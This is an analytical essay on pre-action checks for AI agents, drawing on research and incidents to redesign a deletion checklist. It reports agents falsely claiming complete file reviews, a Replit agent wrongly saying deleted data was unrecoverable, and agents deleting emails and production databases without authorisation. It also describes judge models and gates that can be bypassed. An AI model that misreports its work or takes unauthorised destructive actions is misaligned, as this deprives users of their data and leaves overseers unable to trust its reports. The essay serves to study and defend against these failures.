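Some of the failed runs ended with the model claiming a step that it had not carried out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit a billing service for security faults or vet a collection of proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every set fitted within the model's context. The researchers then compared each report with the log of tool calls, using a lenient test that counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had reached the model.

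In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened by that measure. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. The combined rate of these two failures ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models within a family did no better. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents raised coverage, but at least 83 per cent of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

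Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file.

These percentages do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, refined mainly against Claude Opus, and built large, nested collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably elicit the behaviour. The comparison between claim and log is still strong evidence, because a program measured which files each agent had opened and the judge model only classified what the report claimed.

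Accounts from real use show the same failure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 679 of the user complaints it collected (10.3 per cent) were about agents reporting actions they had not performed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, a user asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent reported 10 of 10 items complete, and the feature then failed because a database column did not exist. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to a different branch from the one the user's request depended on, and reported "Done". The tests did not check which branch the changes were on.

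The cause of this behavior is less certain. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards reports that look successful and does not reliably distinguish them from successful work, but they did not test this. If they are right, a tick in an agent's own to-do list is weak evidence that the item was done, since the same tendency that leads to false reports could also lead the agent to tick items falsely.

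### Rules lost in a summary

When a session nears its context limit, most scaffolds prompt the model to summarise the work so far and continue from the summary alone. Engineers call this compaction. It resembles a crew change in which the new pilots receive only the previous crew's notes.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked three rules through repeated summaries in long programming tasks. The agents had to recreate a program without copying the original, wrapping it in new code or using the internet. The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary was missing about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. A rule that one summary omits cannot reappear in the next, because nothing restates it. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries missing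 2.73 rules on average and Claude Opus 4.6's only 0.51.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost 6.2 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a requirement about what to build from the files it has already written. An instruction such as "do not touch the live database" may exist only in the conversation, and almost all the items on a pre-action checklist are of this kind.

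Losing a rule does not always lead to breaking it. In the programming tasks, the cheating began before the first summary, so lost rules cannot explain how it started. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a lost rule changes behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, when the user told it to carry on without authorising any deletion, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction not to act. When Wang and colleagues restated that instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

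The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the constraint (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it (37 per cent). The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds, each with five versions of the follow-up message, so they are not fully independent. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model weaker than the leading commercial ones.

In a wider test, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17 per cent of constraints on average, compared with 81 per cent in real sessions. The test probably exaggerates the loss in normal use, because each constraint appeared only once, at the start of a long history mostly stitched together from unrelated conversations, and the summaries were written mostly by smaller models. Keeping the constraints in a separate list and adding them back after each summary preserved over 90 per cent.

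An agent can also become less likely to follow a rule that is still in its context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this dilution from the loss of a rule when the context is summarized. Kutomanov describes a benchmark of 50-turn conversations in which compliance with even a single constraint fell by more than 11 per cent between the first turn and the last. In another benchmark, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. That supports placing a reminder close to the action, though the requirements concerned the form of an answer rather than actions.

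### Deletions despite an instruction to wait

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorted 199 incidents involving AI agents by root cause. The agent broke an explicit rule from its user, such as a ban on changes, in only eight of them. Another 27 involved high-impact actions for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower permissions, and 25 involved the wrong target. These counts cover only reported cases, so they don't measure how often agents disobey.

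A very similar case prompted the inbox experiment. Yue, a safety director at Meta Superintelligence, reported that the agent OpenClaw deleted emails from her inbox without her approval, although she had told it to wait. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), she attributed this to the agent losing her instruction when it summarised its conversation history. Her explanation is an inference, and the experiment makes it plausible but does not prove it for her session.

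In July 2025 the founder of SaaStr, a business for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted the production database, which held real data, during a declared code freeze. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records that the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the agent then told him the data could not be restored, but the platform's rollback restored it.

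The successful rollback shows that the agent's statement was false, but not why the agent deleted the database. The freeze instruction may have dropped out of its context, or the instruction may still have been there and the agent acted anyway. Asking the agent afterwards would not settle this, because its answer is newly generated text and may be no more reliable than its statement about the rollback. An apology is no better as evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging files. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent of cases, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21 per cent.

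Two deletions in 2026 had more specific causes. At DataTalks.Club, an agent relied on an out-of-date record of what existed when it ran a command to remove cloud infrastructure, and it destroyed the production database and its automated snapshots. At PocketOS, an agent working on a test system found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the public account of a nine-second deletion that spring, apparently the PocketOS one, did not reconstruct or audit the instructions that reached the agent, so nobody can tell whether a text checklist failed or the agent had none. The owners at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS recovered their data from a rollback or backup that the agent could not reach.

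## Checks by code or a second model before an agent acts

Every tool call passes through the scaffold, so the scaffold's code can stop a command before it runs. A gate is a check in that code that must pass before an action can proceed. To enforce the rule about confirming a backup before deleting a database, a gate could look up the backups itself whenever the model issued a delete command, and refuse the command if it found none. This would work even if the model had lost the rule in a summary or ticked the item falsely. But the programmer has to foresee the command and choose the right test. At PocketOS, a test for whether a backup existed would probably have passed, because the backups were on the volume that the agent was about to delete.

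### When to check

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on setting and enforcing rules for agents. It distinguishes checks that a system can run before an agent starts, before each action, and after the agent finishes.

A system can check an agent's whole plan before the agent starts. *Prefix Executability* (2026) includes a checklist for this. Each step must call a tool that exists and supply the arguments that tool needs, each value must come from the request or an earlier step, and any authorization must come before the action that needs it. If the system rejects a bad plan, there is nothing to undo because the agent has not acted yet. But the check requires a complete plan, and many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last.

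During the work, the system can check each action just before it runs, as an airliner's takeoff warning does when the pilots advance the throttles. *StateMirror* (2026) precisely defines what such a check looks for. Each action *a* assumes a set of conditions, φ(*a*). An edit to a file, for example, assumes that the file exists. H(*a*, *s*) is the subset of those conditions that are false in the current state *s*, and a tool call counts as hallucinated if H(*a*, *s*) is not empty. Such a check uses current information, but it doesn't account for actions the agent has not chosen yet, so it can approve several steps that are harmless separately but harmful together.

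After an agent acts, the system can check the record of what it did. This cannot prevent harm from that action, but it can keep the agent from building on a mistake. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a read-only check that runs after each action, such as a database query to see whether the intended change is there. The check returns true, false or unknown, with unknown included because a change can take time to appear.

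*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* also tested messages that the scaffold sends when an agent tries to stop. One tells the agent to run what it changed and to report the work as unverified if it cannot. The paper calls these messages completion gates, but they are reminders, because the scaffold accepts the agent's next attempt to stop regardless of what the agent did in between.

Blocking unsafe actions does not guarantee a good result. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customer transactions in which the system blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and note that the evidence for it comes from a single study.

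A narrower gate did better in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026). The code blocked any call that would change data until the agent had completed a required verification. None of 467 such calls ran before the verification, against 4.3 per cent without the gate. The rule guarantees that result, so the more useful finding is that the agent still succeeded about as often (49.0 per cent of tasks, against 46.2). Restricting the agent to certain tools in each phase of the task instead cut success to 20 per cent and did not reduce the early calls. The gate at the tool call may have avoided this drop because a blocked agent could complete the verification and try again.

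### Silent failures

The actions that most need a check are those that go wrong without an error message. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied checks by code on two kinds of action, shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and edits to program files. Althoubi fixed the correct effect of each action in advance, so that every trial had one of three outcomes:

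- In a success, the action has the intended effect.
- In a clean failure, the system refuses the action or it has no effect, and the agent is told and can try again.
- In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and nothing signals an error.

Suppose an agent reads a file, someone adds a line near the top, and the agent then replaces lines 40 to 52. The edit overwrites the wrong lines, but the tool reports success. A later check may also miss the error, since a test can pass if it doesn't cover the damaged lines.

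Code can determine some things exactly, such as whether a program is installed. When the information is incomplete, a check can abstain instead of guessing. For example, the search program grep accepts a British spelling of its colour option, which a list compiled from its help text might lack. In that case, a check that always gave a verdict would reject a valid command. The designer must decide what happens after an abstention. Althoubi's command check lets the command through, while the editing tool rejects the edit.

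### Shell commands

Althoubi assembled 9,930 commands for 482 installed programs. One fifth were valid, human-written examples from a public collection. The rest were altered copies, divided equally among four faults: a program that does not exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option and an invalid short option. The check tested each command's syntax with the shell's parser, looked for the program, and compared the options with the program's help text. It took about 2.5 milliseconds per command once it had read the help text.

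| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program exists | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, abstaining on the most ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks caught half the faults because two of the four equal-sized groups of faults were exactly the kinds they test for. If agents mostly got options wrong, the same checks would catch far fewer. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the check had failed to find in the help text. Having the check abstain on ambiguous options, those with one dash and several letters, removed some of these false alarms. This lost no detections, but only because none of the planted faults took that form.

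The false alarms matter more in practice than in the test, where 80 per cent of the commands were invalid. If an agent issued 1,000 commands and 20 were invalid, the full check would catch about 19 of them and flag 98 valid ones, so five out of six alarms would be false. Althoubi's solution blocks a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and warns the agent when an option looks wrong. Even the exact checks can block valid commands in real use, because the program search misses shortcuts that a user has defined.

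The shell normally reports many of these faults anyway, such as a missing program or an unknown option, and the agent can read the message. Checking first helps most when a command chains several steps, because the shell may run the early ones before it reaches the faulty one.

### Code edits

The results for edits are more striking because the errors were often silent. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files, wrote out the correct result of each, and expressed each edit in several formats. Some formats quote the text to be changed or the lines around it, and others give only a location. Before applying the edits, Althoubi changed the files' indentation or shifted their lines, as can happen after an agent reads a file but before its edit arrives.

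| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly after the file changed | Applied wrongly with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Standard diff, which includes surrounding lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quoted text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

After a shift of one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1 per cent of the files. Replacing a whole function by name went wrong 12.7 per cent of the time even when the file had not changed, because another function had the same name. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed safely because the tool reported when it could not find a match. But this method also rejects many good edits, and the agent then has to read the file again.

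Safety also depends on what the tool does when it finds several matches. When Althoubi let the tool use the first match it found, quoted text produced silent errors in about 2 per cent of trials. When the tool accepted the closest match, 39.3 per cent of edits that changed more than one place went wrong silently.

Althoubi's editing tool accepts a match only if it is unique, or if it is at least 90 per cent similar and clearly better than the next-best match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51 per cent of single edits to changed files, compared with 98 per cent for the closest-match method.

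### What a check by code leaves out

Althoubi's checks test whether an action can be carried out as written, not whether it is the right action, so a correctly typed command that deletes the wrong database passes. The faults were artificial, and Althoubi ran the checks on only 42 commands and nine edits written by an actual model, all of them valid, so the study does not show how often agents make these errors. It also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but does not try to evade the checks.

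Code can check some policy questions if somebody writes the rule into it. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), gates read an airline's database before the agent changes it and check, for example, whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation or whether the agent has read a record before writing to it. They prevented a meaningful portion of the silent errors on a customer-service benchmark. But translating a rule into formal terms can introduce errors, which the gate will then enforce consistently. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, models' translations of plain language into a planning language had the right meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the time.

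### A model that writes a checklist for one action

When code cannot settle a question, a second model can judge it. In the simplest version, the model answers yes or no. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) uses this check before each step that changes something, and blocks the step when the probability of "no" reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more wrong steps but also more correct ones.

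In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to check a coding agent's proposed actions. Their best version calls the model twice. In the first call, the model reads the task, the history and the proposed action, then writes a checklist for that action, marking each item "must", "should" or "nice". The prompt calls for items that could show the action is wrong, so that the checklist doesn't just describe the agent's plan. In the second call, the model scores each item from 0 to 1, gives reasons, and then scores the action as a whole. Because the action hasn't run yet, the model has to predict its outcome.

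If the score is below a threshold, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them all, and the agent carries out the best one. The check therefore chooses between actions and does not forbid any.

Zou and colleagues tested this on 500 real software repair tasks. With the agent running on MiniMax-M2.7, the share solved rose from 75.47 to 77.20 per cent, or about nine more tasks, and the cost rose by 9 per cent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share solved rose from 72.60 to 74.27 per cent and the cost by 13 per cent. Neither cost figure includes running the small model. The agent considered alternatives at fewer than 4 per cent of its steps.

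The gain on MiniMax is hard to distinguish from chance, because the baseline varied by 1.4 points either way between runs. Zou and colleagues also chose the threshold for that model using 202 of the same 500 tasks. The DeepSeek result is more convincing, since they did not tune the threshold for it and its baseline varied by only about half a point.

Writing the checklist first made little measurable difference. A version trained to give only a score solved 76.93 per cent of tasks on MiniMax and 73.20 per cent on DeepSeek, so the checklist added about one solved task in 500 on one model and five in 500 on the other.

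The timing of checks seems to matter more than their frequency. In single runs, MiniMax solved 76.6 per cent of tasks when checks ran only as it was finishing its work, and 75.0 per cent, slightly below the baseline, when they ran every fifth step. When MiniMax checked its own actions at every step, the cost more than tripled and the success rate did not improve. The success rate fell to about 70 per cent when the agent had to propose deliberately different actions for a verifier to choose from, apparently because this disrupted its usual way of working.

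Zou and colleagues also describe one case in which a checklist changed the choice. An agent had to fix a function that misidentified certain web addresses. Without a checklist, a large model chose an edit that would have fixed the reported addresses but still let the function accept malformed ones. When it also saw each action's result, it chose an edit that would have rejected some valid addresses. With both the results and a checklist, it chose to run a harmless test first. That choice was safe, but the model made it partly because it thought the code might already be correct, although an earlier test in the same session had shown the code failing. One selected example also cannot show how often checklists help.

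### A model that judges each item against the state

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rehearse its tool calls in a simulation before using the real tools. Code first checks that each tool exists and that its arguments have the right form. A model then checks that the arguments make sense, generates a plausible response from the tool, and updates a written record of the state, such as which files are in which folder.

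When the agent finishes a rehearsal, a judge model turns the user's request into a checklist, usually of four to eight verifiable outcomes. For a request to create a folder and move a report into it, one item might be that the folder is inside "document". The judge marks each item as completed, in progress, failed or impossible, based mainly on the state record. If any item fails, the agent gets the judge's comments and rehearses again, up to three times. Once a rehearsal succeeds, the real agent receives its plan as guidance.

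The judge approved 91.3 per cent of correct solutions and rejected 87.5 per cent of wrong ones, so it approved about one wrong solution in eight. When it saw responses from the real tools instead of simulated ones, it approved 96.7 per cent of the correct solutions but rejected no more of the wrong ones.

Gecko raised GPT-4o's average score on a benchmark of tool use from 76.93 to 84.62 per cent, and GPT-5.5's from 75.63 to 81.11. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system in turn and ran GPT-4o on the benchmark's longer tasks:

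| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 61.0% |
| Whole procedure in a single prompt | 58.0% |
| Gecko without the judge and its checklist | 61.5% |
| Gecko without the state record | 68.0% |
| Gecko without argument checks | 70.5% |
| Full Gecko | 72.0% |

Almost the whole gain disappeared when Zhang and colleagues removed the judge and the checklist together, so the result does not show how much the checklist matters on its own. The single prompt did worse than no check at all, which suggests that a model cannot easily plan, simulate and judge in one pass. The full version used 108,700 tokens per task, compared with 30,200 for GPT-4o alone. On simpler tasks, it raised the average time from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1 cent to 2.6 cents.

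Gecko also doesn't stop an agent when every rehearsal fails, and the agent goes ahead with the real tools without guidance. The simulation works poorly for tools that depend on hidden or changing data, so in the customer-service tests Zhang and colleagues ran the read-only tools for real and simulated only those that make changes.

### Whether a second model catches different errors

Gecko used the same model to plan and to judge. Two pilots' checks on each other fail if both hold the same false expectation, and two copies of one model may share many such expectations.

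*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each model approves answers and how hard each error is to spot, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were consistently higher when it had written the answer itself. A fresh context therefore does not make a model an independent check on its own work.

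*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also make similar mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base design. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), that study covered more than 350 models, and on one leaderboard two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. With four options per question, chance would give 33 per cent. Some of the shared errors may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

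Stronger models also make errors that are harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which gave the checker a reason to reject the answer. When strong models made an early mistake, their later steps stayed consistent with it, so the checker was more likely to accept the answer.

A different model can still catch problems the original missed. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), the original model and a second one audited the same test tasks. Both found the main fault, that three of five tasks relied on data nobody had loaded. Only the second model found three other problems, including a file in the wrong folder. This was a single application, so it shows only that such a gain is possible.

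The largest comparison, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), had less encouraging results. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Each wrong piece was paired with a correct one by the same author for the same request. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong code, while three strict ones rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct code. No reviewer's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code, so the strict reviewers were mostly rejecting more code of both kinds.

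These reviewers judged code with limited information about the assumptions behind it. Gecko's judge was much better than they were at separating right from wrong, although it was the same model as the planner, perhaps because it could compare each item with a record of the state. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison, but a reviewer that sees only what the author saw is unlikely to discover that an assumption they share is false.

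## Which checklist rules fit an agent scaffold

A cockpit rule is worth copying for an agent only if the problem it solves also affects the agent. Some rules exist because pilots get bored, lose their place or see what they expect to see. Others exist because the work is hard to undo and conditions can change between the check and the action. Agents face all the problems in the second group but only some of the human ones.

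### An agent about to delete customer records

Suppose an online shop keeps its customer accounts in a live database and has a copy for testing. An employee asks an agent to "clear out the expired trial accounts". The agent writes a command that deletes every account with no payment in the past year. This is a mistake, because some active customers use a free plan and have never paid. The project's instructions contain a text checklist to read before any deletion:

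1. Take care with customer data.
2. Check that the command is valid.
3. Confirm which database the command will reach.
4. Confirm that no freeze on changes is in force.
5. Confirm that a current backup exists.
6. Confirm that the command selects the right records.
7. Check whether other tables depend on those records.
8. Confirm that the user asked for this deletion.
9. Never delete from the invoices table.
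10. Run the deletion in a way that allows cancelling it.
11. Tell the team.
12. Confirm that every item above is complete.

### Starting the check at the tool call

The crew at Detroit missed the one list that had no definite cue. A scaffold can avoid this problem because the agent's command has to pass through it, so it can run the check then, even if the model does not call for it. A scaffold therefore does not need the cockpit rules about who calls for a list and when, which exist because a paper card cannot trigger its own check.

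The scaffold still has to identify which calls need the check. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a program that checks an agent's calls before they change a customer-service database. Those calls are easy to identify because the agent has only six tools that change anything. An agent that can run any shell command has far more ways to do damage.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one solution, used in the company's coding agent. In auto mode, read-only tools run freely, and so do edits to files inside the project, which are easy to review and reverse. A second model judges other calls unless a narrow rule set by the user allows them. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the second model examines the script as well as the command that starts it. Anthropic also suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they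 would let the most dangerous commands skip this check.

The PocketOS deletion shows why a checklist's trigger matters. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database with a single call to the cloud provider, causing a 30-hour outage. According to a report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch and did not stop to ask. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* cautions that some of the details came from the chatbot itself. If the account is right, the call deleted a storage volume, so a trigger that looked only for delete commands sent to the database would have missed it.

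The shop can make recognition easier by giving the agent's ordinary login read-only access to the live system and providing one tool that can delete, so the check needs to run in only one place. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly advises developers to combine automatic checks with strict access controls.

### A verdict on each rule

The table covers the rules that apply once the check has started. "Tested" means researchers have tried the rule, or something very close to it, on agents or language models, whether or not it worked.

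| Cockpit rule | Problem it answers | Verdict for agents | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few items | Pilots rush or skip long lists | Tested; holds for lists a model reads | Fairly strong, but mostly from rules about wording |
| Killer items first | Interruptions cut lists short | Not applicable | Effects of position differ between models |
| Repeat critical items after a change of plan | The correct setting may change | Plausible but untested | Indirect, from edits based on old readings |
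| Answer with a value | Pilots answer without looking | Plausible but untested | Indirect, from agents' false reports |
| Separate setting from checking | Memory slips | Tested; the benefit depends on the model | Moderate |
| Use a second checker | One person's false expectation | Tested; helps if it has its own evidence | Moderate |
| Restart after an interruption | Pilots lose their place | Plausible but untested | Indirect, from restating lost rules |
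| Announce completion | Nobody can tell whether a list is finished | Tested; fails if the agent makes the announcement | Strong on false claims, weaker on remedies |
| Avoid tight coupling to the action | Crews need time to correct errors | Not applicable to gates | Reasoning only |
| Add no items merely to settle an incident | Lists grow until crews stop respecting them | Plausible but untested | Indirect, from the effect of long lists |
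| Touch controls and follow the panel layout | Eyes wander | Not applicable | An agent calling tools has no hand or gaze to guide |

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the list grows, so the written checklist should include only items that the model alone can act on. Code does not overlook items on a long list, but each check it makes can block a good call. If 12 independent checks each wrongly block 1 per cent of good calls, together they block 11.4 per cent (1 − 0.99^12).

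JevAct used a language model to turn an airline's policy into 86 yes-or-no questions about six tools, which a smaller model answered before each change to the database. It then dropped 17 questions that the smaller model had answered with a confident "violation" on more than 10 per cent of a tool's logged calls. Measuring questions this way is a better basis for choosing them than arguing about their importance, but the filter did not check whether the calls were correct. It could not distinguish a question the model misjudged from a rule that agents often broke, so a developer should not use it to remove a killer item.

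Somebody seems to have added the shop's item about invoices after an accident, a habit Degani and Wiener warned airlines against. Removing the agent's permission to delete from that table would solve the problem without lengthening the checklist.

**Order and timing.** A gate lets an action through only if every check passes, so an interruption cannot cause a critical item to be missed, and the order of the checks affects only how soon a failed check stops the action. A gate should not check early, because the scaffold can hold a database call for as long as necessary and the records could change between an early check and the call.

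**Separate and second checks.** *Think Before You Act* includes a test of JevAct's parts on 50 airline-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent succeeded on 50 per cent of the tasks alone, 57 per cent with the smaller model's questions, 68 per cent with checks by code, and 72 per cent with both. Each version ran once, and the difference between 68 and 72 per cent is two tasks. When the scaffold sent back every database change once without examining it, the agent still succeeded on only 50 per cent.

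Another model, gpt-oss-120b, did benefit from this empty challenge. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 32 to 42 per cent, as much as with the full check. Some models improve when they are just told to look again, while others improve only when the check finds something specific.

A second checker also needs evidence that the agent has not shaped. Anthropic's judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it that a dangerous action was safe. Adding explanations and tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But without tool results, the judge cannot tell whether the agent got a record number from a query or made it up. In the shop's case, the scaffold would have to look up the records itself.

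Pilots usually have to read a gauge to state a changing value, but a model can write "backup at 03:00" as easily as "confirmed" without checking the backup. The scaffold should therefore get the time from the backup service and record it. A comparison of agents that must state values with agents that only tick items is still missing.

Wording can also let an item pass unexamined. JevAct's telephone-support checklist once treated a step about enabling roaming as settled if the customer was not travelling, even when nobody had asked. The developers fixed this by telling the model that wrote the checklist not to treat an undiscussed condition as ruled out. The shop's item about dependent tables needs the same rule, so that "no dependent tables found" counts as an answer only after a search for them.

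**Changes and interruptions.** If a gate blocks a deletion and the agent rewrites the command, the scaffold should run all the checks on the new version. JevAct does not always do this. It allows two revisions of a call that changes the database, then lets the next proposal through unchecked so that a check cannot block the agent forever. In the shop example, the third version of the deletion would reach the customer records unchecked.

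A gate that runs from the beginning each time does not need to keep track of its position, so restarting it takes very little work. Summarising the agent's conversation is a more serious interruption because the summary can omit the rules themselves. Restating the lost instruction reduced unauthorised deletions in the inbox experiment, but Wang and colleagues did not test rerunning a checklist.

**Completion.** Smyth and colleagues found that agents often falsely reported complete reviews, so an agent's own completion call is weak evidence, and the scaffold should write the record from the results of its own checks. For example, in JevAct's telephone-support version, the smaller model looks for any troubleshooting steps not yet done before the agent can give up on a customer's problem.

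All eight agent models did better with this version, and the share of tasks they solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 points. JevAct also checked database changes in these tests, so the completion check may not account for the whole gain. The gain disappeared when a different model played the customers, with an estimated change of −1.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

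### The redesigned check

Half of the shop's 12 items can leave the list. "Take care with customer data" names nothing to check. The database rejects an invalid command with an error message, so the agent can correct it without a checklist. Permissions protect the invoices table. The delete tool always works in a way that allows cancellation, notifies the team and records which checks passed. The other six items need different treatment:

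- **Gates:** Code reads the name of the connected database, the freeze setting, and the time and location of the newest backup. It blocks the call unless the database is the one the user named, no freeze is in force, and the backup is less than a day old and stored where the agent's login cannot delete it.
- **Fresh readings:** The tool carries out the deletion inside a transaction, a group of changes that a database makes permanent together or not at all. It counts the records removed from every table, including dependent ones, and cancels the transaction. Code can obtain these numbers, but it does not know what they should be.
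- **A person's decision:** The employee sees the database name, the counts and a sample of the records, and decides whether this is the deletion they meant.

In the example, the trial run finds 1,240 accounts, 310 of which have been active in the past month. The employee expected about 900 accounts, none of them active, so these counts reveal the mistake. The command would have passed every gate, because the database was correct, the backup was recent and no freeze was in force.

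The person has to approve the specific deletion because the original request was vague. Anthropic's log of internal incidents contains two similar cases. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete them from the shared server. Branches are separate lines of work on a program. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name.

However, people are poor at reviewing a long stream of commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's judge model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Of the 116 commands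 the model missed, people caught six.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and careful engineers might do better than its testers, who were not protecting their own projects. The decline over a session still resembles that of pilots who check settings that are nearly always right. The shop should involve the employee only at the end, and give them figures to compare with what they expected. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. They may examine plans more closely, although a plan also contains more to object to.

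### If the records change after the check

Suppose the employee corrects the request, the agent proposes deleting 930 accounts, and the employee approves the list at 14:02. The tool starts deleting at 14:20. By then, three of the customers have upgraded to a paid plan. If the tool reruns a command that selects trial accounts, it will spare those three but may also delete accounts that have expired since 14:02, which nobody approved. If it deletes the 930 accounts on the approved list, it will delete three paying customers' accounts.

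The approved list has the same weakness as Althoubi's edits by line number, and the delete tool can fix it the same way, by matching contents instead of positions. It stores each approved account number with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the record's contents. At 14:20 it opens a transaction, locks the records so that nobody else can change them, and compares their new fingerprints with the stored ones. Three differ, so it cancels the deletion and presents a new list.

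Holding the first transaction open until the employee answered would also prevent changes, but it could lock customers out of their accounts for 18 minutes. Some actions, such as deleting a storage volume, have no transaction. The shop could instead disable the volume first and destroy it a week later, so that an error missed by the check could still be corrected during that week.

### Testing that the gate works

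A broken gate, like a broken takeoff warning, looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. Degani and Wiener used the psychologist James Reason's term "resident pathogens" for faults that lie dormant in a system until they combine with another error. A disconnected gate is one such fault.

The gate should block an action if any part of the check fails. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a guard in which a model judges each proposed action, and an error, an invalid answer or a timeout stops the action just as a "block" verdict does. JevAct is more permissive. It counts a condition as violated only if the smaller model gives it a 5 per cent chance or less of being met, so a condition that is probably not met can still pass. That avoids needless interruptions in customer service, but for a permanent deletion, doubtful cases should go to a person.

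The scaffold should also test the gate before each deletion. It can first send a request to delete a dummy record from a small database that has no backup, and the gate must block it. It then sends a harmless request that meets every condition, and the gate must allow it, because a gate that blocked everything would also pass the first test. If either result is wrong, the scaffold disables the delete tool.

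The planted requests have to follow the same route as the agent's own requests. A test that runs the checking code directly would miss an update that had stopped the scaffold from sending calls to that code. Bench tests of the Detroit warning unit similarly could not reveal that it had lost power. Testing before each deletion also avoids the gap that Spanair left by testing once a day.

### What developers advise

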